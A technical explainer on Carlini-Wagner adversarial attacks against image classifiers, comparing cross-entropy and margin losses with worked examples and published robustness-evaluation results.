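# Carlini-Wagner attacks and their loss functions

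## What a loss function does in a robustness test

A Carlini-Wagner attack is a method for finding a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three such attacks, one for each common way of measuring the size of a change. Researchers use these attacks mostly to test models, and they count a model as robust if a strong attack needs a large change to fool it or can't fool it at all. Each attack searches for a change using a loss function, a formula that turns the model's output into a single number, which the search tries to raise or lower. If the loss function is poorly chosen, the search can miss changes that would have worked, and the model then looks more robust than it is.

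### Classifiers, logits and softmax

A classifier assigns an input, here usually an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers in this field very often use three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits, ten classes), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures, ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes).

A neural network usually classifies in two stages. It first computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, written z. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities:

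p_i = exp(z_i) / sum_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a network with the classes cat, dog and fox produces the logits 5, 3 and 1. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the network predicts cat, the class with the highest probability. Adding the same number to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities. Doubling the logits to 10, 6 and 2 raises the probability of cat to 0.982 without changing the prediction. Several known failures of attacks begin with this increase in confidence.

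### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly by altering the image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They called the altered image an adversarial example. The alteration is called the perturbation and written δ, so the original image x becomes x + δ.

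Random noise is much less effective at causing errors than perturbations computed for a particular network. In one MNIST experiment, with pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations computed for that network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to 0%. A robustness test has to search for failures because random trials can miss rare ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

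Before looking, the tester has to settle what the attacker wants, knows and may do. (NIST (2025), the US standards institute, arranges its official terminology for attacks on machine learning under much the same headings.)

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs one chosen wrong class, the target class t, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any class other than the true class y. Carlini and Wagner regard the untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. They therefore ran only targeted attacks, and reported separate results for the easiest target, a random target and the hardest one.

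Robustness tests usually assume white-box access, which means that the attacker has the complete model, including all its parameters, and can compute anything from it. Carlini and colleagues defend this assumption with a principle from cryptography, that a defence should hold even against someone who knows how it works. A model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands one who knows less, but a model that withstands a less informed attacker may still fail against a white-box one.

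What the attacker may do comes down to a limit on the size of δ. Three distances are in common use:

- L0 counts the pixels that change.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel.

The L0, L2 and L-infinity distances can rank the same two perturbations differently. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L-infinity distance of 0.1. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 under all three. The single-pixel change is smaller under L0 and L2 but ten times larger under L-infinity, so a robustness figure means little without the distance used to measure it. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three matches human perception exactly. Carlini and colleagues call limits on these distances a poor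 match for real threats but still find them useful, because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### Why the attacker needs a loss

White-box access lets the attacker compute gradients. A gradient measures, for every pixel, how much a tiny change to that pixel would raise or lower a chosen number. The number that directly measures the attacker's success, 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right, does not provide a useful gradient. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes this number, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. Exactly at the boundary between two classes, the number jumps and the gradient does not exist.

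Attackers therefore optimise a smooth substitute, or surrogate. The familiar choice is cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers are trained to minimise. For the true class y, it is −log p_y. In the example above, cat has probability 0.867 and the cross-entropy is 0.14. Suppose a small perturbation moves the logits from 5, 3 and 1 to 4.5, 3.5 and 1. The network still predicts "cat", so the yes-or-no number has not changed, but the cross-entropy has risen to 0.34, so the attacker can tell that the perturbation helped. An untargeted attacker raises the cross-entropy of the true class, and a targeted attacker lowers the cross-entropy of the target class.

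A substitute loss can mislead, though. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out that cross-entropy suits training for a reason that does not carry over to attacks. Suitably scaled cross-entropy is never lower than the classification error, so reducing the loss to a low value in training ensures that the error is low too. An attacker instead tries to raise the loss, but a high loss does not guarantee an error.

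In their illustration, which has ten classes, the attacker can reach two perturbed images. On the first, the network gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The answer is still correct, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. On the second, the true class gets 0.49 and a single wrong class gets 0.51. The answer is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first image and reports failure, even though the second is an adversarial example. An attacker using the margin loss, which compares the true class only with the most probable wrong class, would pick the second. This constructed case proves that maximising cross-entropy doesn't guarantee finding an adversarial example within reach, but experiments are needed to measure how often real networks offer the attacker such a choice.

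### Two kinds of test

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. In the targeted version:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that the classifier assigns x + δ to class t

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation under the chosen distance metric, and the altered pixels must stay in the valid range. The tester runs the attack on many images and reports the mean or median distance and the attack's success rate.

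A fixed-budget attack starts from a size limit, epsilon, and asks whether any perturbation within it works:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) such that ‖δ‖ ≤ epsilon

The result is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, describes the minimum-norm problem as the more complex of the two because the attack must both find a valid adversarial example and shrink its perturbation.

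If the tester knew the smallest working perturbation for every image, they could calculate the robust accuracy at any budget by counting the images whose smallest perturbation is larger than that budget. In practice, the tester has only the perturbations that the attack found. The table below gives invented figures for five images, all classified correctly before the attack, and a weak attack that always finds a perturbation twice as large as necessary.

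| Image | Smallest perturbation that works | Perturbation the weak attack finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Mean distance | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.03 | 40% | 80% |

Both columns describe the same model, but the weak attack makes it look twice as robust on either measure, and a tester who sees only the right-hand column cannot tell that the result is inflated. Anyone can verify an adversarial example by running the model on it, but a failed search does not prove that none exists, because a better search might have found one. The robust accuracy and mean distance measured with an attack are therefore upper bounds on the true values.

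A lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget works. Such proofs are hard to obtain, and most networks have none. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the available methods often applied only to networks designed with a proof in mind. When a proof exists, it shows how far an attack's figure could be from the true one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested an MNIST network whose developers had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%. AutoAttack, their set of four attacks, lowered the figure to 93.96%, and a proof guaranteed at least 93.32%. The true figure therefore lies between those two values, which are less than one percentage point apart, and the reported figure was too high.

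### Projected gradient descent

Most fixed-budget tests use projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an L-infinity budget it works as follows:

1. Start at the original image or, more often, at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any pixel has left the allowed range, put it back at the nearest allowed value (this is the projection). Return to step 2.

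In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used a budget of 8 and steps of 2 on CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255. A pixel with the value 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the attack starts it at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel goes to 107, then to 109, and the projection returns it to 108.

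The number of steps alone can change a network's measured robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, and it was 87.3% accurate on unaltered images. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, an older attack that takes one large step. It was 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points.

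They also had reason to think that PGD came close to the best a gradient-based attack could do. When they started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. That experiment used cross-entropy as the loss, so the clustering is good evidence that PGD was maximising cross-entropy about as well as repeated restarts allow. It doesn't show whether the same search would have found more adversarial examples with a different loss.

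Three years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defence papers. They measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for 48 of them, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. The robust accuracy of the network that Mądry's group had released fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein named two reasons why ordinary PGD can fail, its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy. The loss is simple to replace because it enters PGD only in step 2, so a tester can leave the rest of the procedure unchanged.

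### Where the question about the loss came from

The idea of searching with a substitute loss is as old as adversarial examples in deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the closest image that a network would assign to a chosen class, and could not solve that problem directly. They minimised a sum instead:

c · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t)

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second pulls the image towards the target class. The constant c sets the balance between them, and the attack searches over values of c for the closest adversarial example. This procedure would give the exact answer for a convex loss, one with a single valley, but neural networks are not convex, so it gives an approximation. The method requires only that the loss be continuous. According to Carlini and Wagner, earlier work most often suggested cross-entropy.

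Carlini and Wagner kept the general form, a distance plus a weighted loss, and tested whether a different loss would work better. Their 2017 IEEE paper compared seven candidates on the same task, some computed from the softmax probabilities and some from the logits. They were responding to a defence called defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5% and so looked strongly robust. The attacks they went on to build succeeded against this defence every time.

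## How the margin loss differs from cross-entropy

The loss on which Carlini and Wagner built their attacks is a gap between two logits. For a targeted attack it is

targeted margin loss = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t , −κ )

The inner maximum is the highest logit among all classes except the target t. Subtracting the target's logit from it gives a gap that is positive while another class has a higher logit and negative once the target's logit is the highest. The attacker minimises the loss, which the outer maximum keeps from falling below −κ. The confidence parameter κ (kappa) is zero or a positive number that the tester chooses. The loss stops falling once the target's logit is κ above the highest other logit. For example, κ = 0 requires only a tie, while κ = 5 requires a lead of 5.

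For an untargeted attack, the true class y takes the place of the target, and there is no floor:

untargeted margin loss = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

The attacker maximises this loss. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) call it the logit margin loss and write it with the same sign. Other authors subtract in the opposite order, so anyone comparing papers has to check the sign first. Here, both losses are the rival's logit minus the logit of the class in question.

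| | Targeted attack | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Class in question | target class t | true class y |
| The attacker | minimises the loss | maximises the loss |
| The attack has succeeded when the gap is | below zero | above zero |

The margin loss depends only on the logit of the true or target class and the highest logit among the other classes. For example, if a four-class network outputs the logits 5, 3, 2 and 0 and the first class is the true one, the untargeted margin loss is 3 − 5 = −2. Lowering the third logit to −10 or raising it to 2.9 leaves the loss at −2. If the third logit passes 3, it replaces the second logit in the loss. Cross-entropy depends on every logit. It starts at 0.176, falls to 0.133 when the third logit drops to −10, and rises to 0.235 when the third logit climbs to 2.9. That last change raises the cross-entropy by a third, although the highest wrong logit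 is still 2 below the true one.

### How each loss weights the logits

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is a weighted sum:

gradient of the loss = sum_i w_i · (gradient of z_i)

The weight w_i is the rate at which the loss changes with logit i. The gradients of the logits depend on the network and the image but not on the loss, so the attacker's choice of loss affects only the weights.

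For the margin loss, the weights are 1 for the rival, −1 for the class in question and 0 for every other class. For cross-entropy, it helps to write the loss for a class c as log(sum_j exp(z_j)) − z_c. The derivative of the first term with respect to z_i is the softmax probability p_i. The weight is therefore p_i for every class other than c, and p_c − 1 for c itself. With the logits 5, 3, 2 and 0, an untargeted attack uses these weights:

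| | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.839 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| Cross-entropy weight | −0.161 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| Margin weight | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The cross-entropy weights are smaller, and they spread the upward push over all three wrong classes. Their size often doesn't matter, because PGD with an L-infinity budget uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient and moves every pixel by a fixed amount. It does matter when a network is so confident that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The spread always has an effect. When the weights are scaled so that the true class has a weight of −1, the wrong classes have weights of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, so nearly 30% of the upward push goes to classes other than the closest rival.

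### Cross-entropy as a smoothed margin

A short calculation turns cross-entropy into something very close to the margin loss. For the target class:

cross-entropy of t = −log( exp(z_t) / sum_j exp(z_j) )

= log( 1 + sum_{i≠t} exp(z_i − z_t) )

= softplus( logsumexp_{i≠t} z_i − z_t )

The margin loss uses the largest rival logit, while cross-entropy uses the logsumexp (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials) of all the rival logits. Cross-entropy then applies softplus(u) = log(1 + exp(u)) to the result, where the margin loss applies its floor.

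The logsumexp is a smooth stand-in for the maximum, and simple limits hold on how far apart they can be. A sum of K − 1 positive terms is at least as large as its largest term and at most K − 1 times as large. Taking logarithms gives

max_{i≠t} z_i ≤ logsumexp_{i≠t} z_i ≤ max_{i≠t} z_i + log(K − 1)

The margin loss uses the largest rival logit, while cross-entropy uses the log-sum-exp of all the rival logits. These two quantities are nearly equal when one rival is far ahead of the others. They differ most when all the rivals tie, by log(K − 1), which is 2.20 logit units for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 6.91 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

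Softplus adds a second difference. For a large positive gap, softplus(u) is almost equal to u. For a large negative gap it is almost flat, close to zero. The cross-entropy weights show both effects if one rewrites them for the rival classes as

p_i = (1 − p_t) · ( p_i / (1 − p_t) )

The first factor comes from softplus and shrinks the whole gradient as the target's probability approaches one. The second factor is class i's share of the probability assigned to non-target classes. These shares add up to one, so the cross-entropy gradient uses a weighted average of the rival classes, whereas the margin loss uses a single rival.

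The same identity holds for the true class, with y in place of t. An untargeted attack therefore starts on the flat part of softplus, because the network is usually confident in the true class at first, while a targeted attack reaches the flat part only after it has succeeded.

With two classes there is only one rival, so the logsumexp and the maximum over rivals are equal. Cross-entropy is then an increasing function of the margin, so the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction, though they can differ in direction when there are three or more classes. One of the seven losses that Carlini and Wagner tried applies softplus to the margin. Apart from an added constant, it differs from cross-entropy only in using the maximum instead of the logsumexp.

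### The two losses over the course of a targeted attack

Suppose the attacker wants the network with logits 5, 3, 2 and 0 to output the fourth class. The margin loss is 5 − 0 = 5, and the cross-entropy is 5.18. The weights are also close, as the first row of the following table shows. The other two rows use invented logits for later in the same attack.

| Stage | Logits | Cross-entropy weights | Margin weights |
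|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 0.839, 0.114, 0.042, −0.994 | 1, 0, 0, −1 |
| Just before success | 3, 2.5, 2, 2.9 | 0.347, 0.211, 0.128, −0.686 | 1, 0, 0, −1 |
| Well past success | 2, 1, 1, 6 | 0.018, 0.007, 0.007, −0.031 | 1, 0, 0, −1 if κ is above 4; otherwise all 0 |

At the start of the attack, the originally predicted class holds nearly all the probability, so cross-entropy's average over the rival classes is almost the same as the top rival alone. Just before the attack succeeds, the probability is spread out, and only about half of cross-entropy's downward push falls on the one class that still beats the target, while the margin loss keeps its whole push on that class. Well after the attack succeeds, the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero.

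Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, proved a general version of this pattern. They divided a targeted attack into three stages. In the first, a class other than the target has a probability of at least 0.9, and the cross-entropy gradient is approximately the gradient of that class's logit minus the gradient of the target's logit. In the second, no class reaches 0.9, and the gradient is a weighted sum of such differences over all the non-target classes, with weights that add up to less than one. In the third, the target has a probability of at least 0.9, and the gradient approaches zero.

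Another experiment compared how many steps each loss needed to change the prediction of ResNet-50, a standard network, on 1,000 ImageNet images. Every step was rescaled to add the same total amount of change, whichever loss was used. Cross-entropy needed 55 steps on average, a loss that only raises the target's logit needed 80, and the margin loss needed 95. Cross-entropy also produced the smallest total L2 perturbation. When each loss's gradient was instead multiplied by the same constant, the averages for cross-entropy and the margin loss were much closer, at 114 and 126 steps.

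This result is a counterexample to the idea that the margin loss is always the better guide, but its cause is less clear. Ozbulak and colleagues credit cross-entropy's speed to the first stage, where it pushes the original class down while pushing the target up. That can explain why it is faster than the loss that only raises the target, but not why it is faster than the margin loss, which pushes on the same two classes. One possible explanation is that cross-entropy pushes several rivals down at once in the middle stage, which may help when there are 999 of them. Another is that the experiment used κ = 20 for the margin loss and adjusted the contributions of the two logits separately, instead of using the plain weights of 1 and −1.

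### When a higher cross-entropy comes with a correct answer

The ten-class example in the previous section, where maximising cross-entropy selects the wrong image, also works with three classes. Suppose the first class is the true one. An image with probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 is classified correctly and has a cross-entropy of 1.08, while an image with probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and (after rounding) 0 is misclassified but has a cross-entropy of only 0.80. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the margin loss is log(0.33/0.34) = −0.03 for the first image and log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 for the second, and maximising it selects the misclassified image.

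The softplus identity shows how wide the zone of disagreement is. Write m for the untargeted margin loss. The limits on the logsumexp then give

softplus(m) ≤ cross-entropy of y ≤ softplus(m + log(K − 1))

The answer changes from correct to wrong at m = 0, where the left side equals log 2 and the right side equals log K. Every wrong answer therefore has a cross-entropy of at least log 2 (0.69), and every correct answer has one below log K, which is 1.10 for three classes, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for 1,000. Between those limits, the cross-entropy alone doesn't determine whether the answer is right. With two classes, both limits are log 2, so there is no such range. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) derives the same two limits.

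These examples assume that the attacker can reach both images. Robey and colleagues worked out a complete case in which the network, the image and the budget are all explicit, and the outcome follows by calculation. The input has two numbers, x1 and x2, and the classifier computes three logits from them:

z_1 = −x2, z_2 = −x1, z_3 = x1

The attack starts at (0, −1), where the logits are 1, 0 and 0. The first class is the true one, and the attacker may move the point by an L2 distance of up to 0.8.

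Changing x1 raises one wrong class's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount. These effects nearly cancel in cross-entropy, because it sums over both classes. Increasing x2 lowers the true class's logit. The perturbation that maximises cross-entropy is therefore (0, 0.8), which gives the logits 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still correct. The perturbation that maximises the margin is (0.57, 0.57), which gives the logits 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57. The third class has the largest logit, so the attack succeeds, although the cross-entropy there is 0.92, lower than the 0.97 at (0, 0.8).

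For any budget between 0.71 and 1, not just 0.8, an attacker who maximises cross-entropy perfectly will wrongly report that this point is robust. The nearest misclassified points lie at a distance of 0.71, but the cross-entropy maximum stays on the vertical line for every budget below 1. More steps or more random starts would not help, because the search has already found the maximum of its loss.

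### BETA, an attack on one wrong class at a time

From this analysis Robey and colleagues derived an attack called BETA, short for Best Targeted Attack. It works as follows:

1. Create a separate perturbation for each wrong class j.
2. Use gradient steps to raise z_j − z_y, the gap between that class and the true class, and return the perturbation to the allowed set after every step.
3. After a fixed number of steps, keep the perturbation with the largest gap.

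"Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game" proves that, for any classifier, an image has an adversarial example within the perturbation budget exactly when some allowed perturbation gives a wrong class a higher score than the correct class. The perturbation that maximizes this gap over all wrong classes is then an adversarial example. Gradient steps on a neural network may stop at a lower local maximum, though, so a failed run of BETA, the paper's attack, does not prove robustness.

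BETA and AutoAttack gave very close robust accuracies when Robey and colleagues ran both on nine CIFAR-10 networks from the top of a public robustness leaderboard, with an L-infinity budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. BETA used 30 steps and a single start for each class, while AutoAttack used four attacks with 100 steps and five restarts. AutoAttack's robust accuracy was lower on every network, by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points. BETA was about five times faster on average.

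The targeted attack inside AutoAttack, cut to 30 steps and a single start, matched or slightly outperformed BETA on all nine networks. BETA's exact recipe is therefore probably not why it did well. The likelier reason is that both attacks aim at individual wrong classes and use gaps between logits.

The difference is larger in a comparison with ordinary PGD. On a smaller network trained to resist ten-step PGD, 45.9% of the test images were still classified correctly after forty steps of PGD, and 43.6% after ten-step BETA. This 2.3-point difference is not due to the loss alone, because BETA runs once for each of the nine wrong classes and so used about 90 steps per image to PGD's 40. Extra steps seem to matter little here, since going from ten to forty steps of PGD lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. Running the attack separately for each class may account for much of the remaining difference.

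### Why the average loss is a poor measure of a model

BETA's guarantee concerns one image and one fixed model. Le and colleagues compared models, asking whether the one with the lower worst-case loss also has the higher robust accuracy. The worst-case loss is the highest average loss an adversary can cause by shifting the test set by a limited amount. In one version, each image has its own limit, which is the usual fixed-budget test. In others, all the images share one limit, so the adversary can change some images a lot and others hardly at all.

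Their first theorem states that ranking models by worst-case loss always agrees with ranking them by robust accuracy only if, for each label, the loss has one value for all correct answers and one higher value for all wrong answers. Such a loss is a rescaled count of errors and has no useful gradient. The second theorem states that, for any budget, there is a data set and a pair of models such that one model has perfect robust accuracy and the other has almost none but a lower worst-case loss. This theorem covers cross-entropy, the margin loss and the DLR loss (a margin divided by another gap between logits).

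The margin loss fails here because averaging can hide errors, even though its sign on each image shows exactly whether the answer is wrong. For example, someone might attack two models on the same 100 images. If the first model is right on every image by a gap of 0.1, its average margin loss is −0.1. If the second is wrong on 99 images by a gap of 0.01 and right on the last by a gap of 100, its average is −0.99. The second model's average looks better because one very confident answer outweighs 99 errors, but its accuracy is 1%.

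Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with lower cross-entropy had the higher classification error. They were looking for such pairs, so the finding shows that this can happen in real networks, but not how often. A tester can use the margin loss to guide an attack on a given image, but should report the share of images the model gets wrong rather than the average loss.

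### Where the margin loss is weaker

The margin weights change abruptly when a different class becomes the highest-scoring wrong class. With logits 5, 3, 2.9 and 0, an untargeted attack raises the second logit and gives the third no weight. If the next step raises the third logit to 3.1, the weight moves entirely from the second class to the third. The pixel gradient can then point in a very different direction, and the attack may undo part of the previous step. Under cross-entropy, the same change moves the second class's weight only from 0.107 to 0.105, and the third's from 0.097 to 0.116. BETA avoids these abrupt changes because each of its runs keeps the same wrong class throughout.

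Robey and colleagues also describe a smoothed margin, for use in training, with an adjustable constant μ:

(1/μ) · log( sum_{j≠y} exp( μ · (z_j − z_y) ) )

The smoothed margin is (1/μ) log Σ exp(μg), where the sum runs over the wrong classes and the gap g is a wrong class's logit minus the true class's logit. It approaches the margin loss as μ grows, and at μ = 1 it is the quantity inside the softplus in cross-entropy. It has been presented as a lower bound on the largest gap, which would mean that a positive value guarantees an error. But it is an upper bound, because a logsumexp is never smaller than its largest term. If two wrong classes each trail the true class by 0.1, the answer is correct and the largest gap is −0.1, but at μ = 1 the smoothed value is 0.59. The excess can be as large as log(K − 1)/μ for K classes, so an attacker who smooths the margin to avoid jumps in its gradient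 brings back some of cross-entropy's ambiguity about whether the answer is wrong.

A more serious weakness is that the margin gradient carries no information about classes other than the current rival. Kanai and colleagues raise this objection when they consider the margin loss for training. The wrong class with the highest logit now is not necessarily the one whose logit the attacker can raise fastest. (They object too that the margin loss lacks a statistical property called infinite-sample consistency, which concerns whether training on unlimited data leads to the best possible classifier. That is a reason against training with the loss and has no bearing on its use in an attack.)

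A small constructed example shows how an attack can fail for this reason. Let an image have two pixels, a and b, and let the attacker change each by at most 1 in either direction. The logits are

z_1 = 5, z_2 = 3 + 0.5a, z_3 = 2 + 4b, z_4 = 0

where a and b stand for the changes, and the first class is the true one. The second class is the rival at the start, and its logit depends only on a. The margin gradient for b is exactly zero. PGD with the margin loss, started from the original image, raises a to 1 and stops at the logits 5, 3.5, 2 and 0 with the answer still correct. Cross-entropy gives the third class a weight of only 0.042, but that logit responds eight times as strongly to its pixel. The attack raises both pixels and reaches the logits 5, 3.5, 6 and 0, which is an error.

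Here the margin loss has its maximum in the right place, since the largest gap within the budget is 6 − 5 = 1, but the search fails to find it. Random starts would fix this, because about three in eight already have the third class as the rival. BETA would also succeed, on its run for the third class. In Robey and colleagues' two-number example, by contrast, cross-entropy has its maximum at a correctly classified point, so a better search for that maximum doesn't help. This is a good reason to prefer the margin loss when the attacker can try several starts or target classes, but the preference is less certain when the attack runs only once.

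Trying every wrong class takes more computation as the number of classes grows. BETA needs nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and would need 999 on ImageNet. Le and colleagues' search also follows the gradient of z_j − z_y, but only for the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. They used the top three on CIFAR-10 and the top ten on ImageNet. In a fixed-budget test of one ImageNet network, this search reduced accuracy to 26.8%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 25.3%. The search may have missed some successful attacks because it tried so few classes, but this comparison can't show how many because the two attacks differ in many other ways.

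Once the target's logit exceeds its largest rival's by κ, the margin loss stays at its floor of −κ and its gradient is zero. A lead of κ means that the target's probability is exp(κ) times the rival's, so κ = 5 requires a ratio of about 148 and κ = 20 requires one of nearly 500 million. Because κ is in logit units, the same value is a weaker requirement for a network whose logits are all twice as large. Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero for their main attacks. Their full objective also includes the size of the perturbation, so once the margin term is flat, the attack can only reduce that size.

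## Running the original attack to find the smallest perturbation

Carlini and Wagner kept Szegedy and colleagues' sum of a distance and a loss, but put the constant c on the loss:

minimise D(δ) + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

D(δ) is the size of the perturbation. The loss f should be zero or below once the network outputs the target class, and positive until then. Carlini and Wagner tried seven formulas for f and built their attacks on the one that gave the smallest perturbations.

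### The test of seven losses

The published paper prints the seven candidates as follows, where p stands for the softmax probabilities.

| Name | Formula |
|---|---|
| f1 | 1 − cross-entropy of t |
| f2 | max( max_{i≠t} p_i − p_t , 0 ) |
| f3 | softplus( max_{i≠t} p_i − p_t ) − log 2 |
| f4 | max( 0.5 − p_t , 0 ) |
| f5 | −log( 2p_t − 2 ) |
| f6 | max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t , 0 ) |
| f7 | softplus( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t ) − log 2 |

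The sixth formula is the targeted margin loss with κ = 0.

Carlini and Wagner combined each formula with three ways of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. Projected gradient descent takes a step and then moves any pixel outside the range back to its edge. Clipped gradient descent lets the pixel variable leave the range but gives the network a clipped copy. Once the variable is far outside the range, small changes to it don't affect the copy, so the gradient is zero and the pixel can get stuck. The third method, a change of variables, writes each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searches over w. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays in range for any w.

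They ran every combination on 1,000 random instances. For each instance they tried 20 values of c, chosen by binary search, with 10,000 steps of Adam at each value, or 200,000 steps in all. (Adam is a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each variable.)

The paper has two versions with different results. The first, from 2016, used untargeted formulas with the true class in place of the target, and the published version used targeted formulas. The table gives the mean L2 distance and the success rate on MNIST with the change of variables. The targeted figures are for a randomly chosen target.

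| Loss | First version, untargeted | Published version, targeted |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 2.03 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) |
| f2 | 1.34 (78%) | 3.22 (44%) |
| f4 | 1.58 (73%) | 4.03 (55%) |
| f5 | 1.11 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) |
| f6 | 1.11 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| f7 | 1.13 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) |

The mean distance for f2 (3.22) is lower than that for f6 (3.47), but it covers only the 44% of cases in which f2 succeeded, and those were probably the easier ones. Among the losses that always succeeded, cross-entropy produced the largest perturbations in both versions, with a mean distance 83% larger than that of f6 in the untargeted test and 25% larger in the targeted one. Both gaps are much smaller than the "factor of three" between best and worst stated in the text of the first version.

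The method of keeping pixels valid also made some difference. In the untargeted test, f6 gave 1.11 with the change of variables, 1.16 with clipping and 1.27 with projection.

### Why did cross-entropy do worse?

In the published paper, Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor results of f1 and f4 to the size of their gradients at the start of the search. If the gradient of the loss is tiny at the original image, c has to be enormous for the loss to outweigh the distance. The gradient then grows rapidly as the image approaches the target class, and with the same c, the distance no longer affects the search. They report an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. The average c for f4 was about a million.

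We can check this argument using the weights from the previous section and a two-class network that initially gives the true class a probability of 0.999999 and the target 0.000001. The table shows how strongly each loss acts on the logit of its class at the start and at the boundary, where both probabilities are 0.5.

| Loss | Pull at the start | Pull at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| f4 | 0.000001 | 0.25 |
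| f2 | 0.000002 | 0.5 |
| Untargeted cross-entropy (f1 in the first version) | 0.000001 | 0.5 |
| Targeted cross-entropy | 0.999999 | 0.5 |
| f6 | 1 | 1 |

The argument applies equally well to f4 and f2. This fits the success rates, since the losses computed from plain probabilities are the ones that often failed. The argument also applies to untargeted cross-entropy, but not to targeted cross-entropy, whose gradient is largest when the target is improbable. The published explanation therefore suits the f1 of the first version better than the f1 it accompanies.

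The first version gave a different reason. Untargeted cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an attacker can keep raising it by moving further from the original image, even after the network misclassifies the input. The search then finds adversarial examples that the network misclassifies with very high confidence but that are far from the original image.

A problem with one pixel, two classes and no limits on pixel values shows both faults. Suppose the true class leads by 4 logit units and each unit of change δ reduces the lead by 2, so the boundary is at δ = 2. The attacker minimises δ² plus c times a loss. The table shows where gradient descent with small steps settles when it starts from δ = 0.

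| c | Margin loss (f6) | Targeted cross-entropy | Untargeted cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.48 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.54 | 0.37 |
| 11 | 2.00 | 2.59 | 11.00 |

With the margin loss, every c from 2 upwards leads to the boundary, because the loss is flat on the other side and the distance term keeps the attack from going further. Targeted cross-entropy overshoots when c is too large, but a careful search over c can find the value, 4, that ends at the boundary. No value of c does this for untargeted cross-entropy, because the attack barely leaves the original image until c is about 10.6 and above that ends more than five times as far away as necessary. An attack that saves the closest misclassified image it passes will overshoot by less than these endpoints do.

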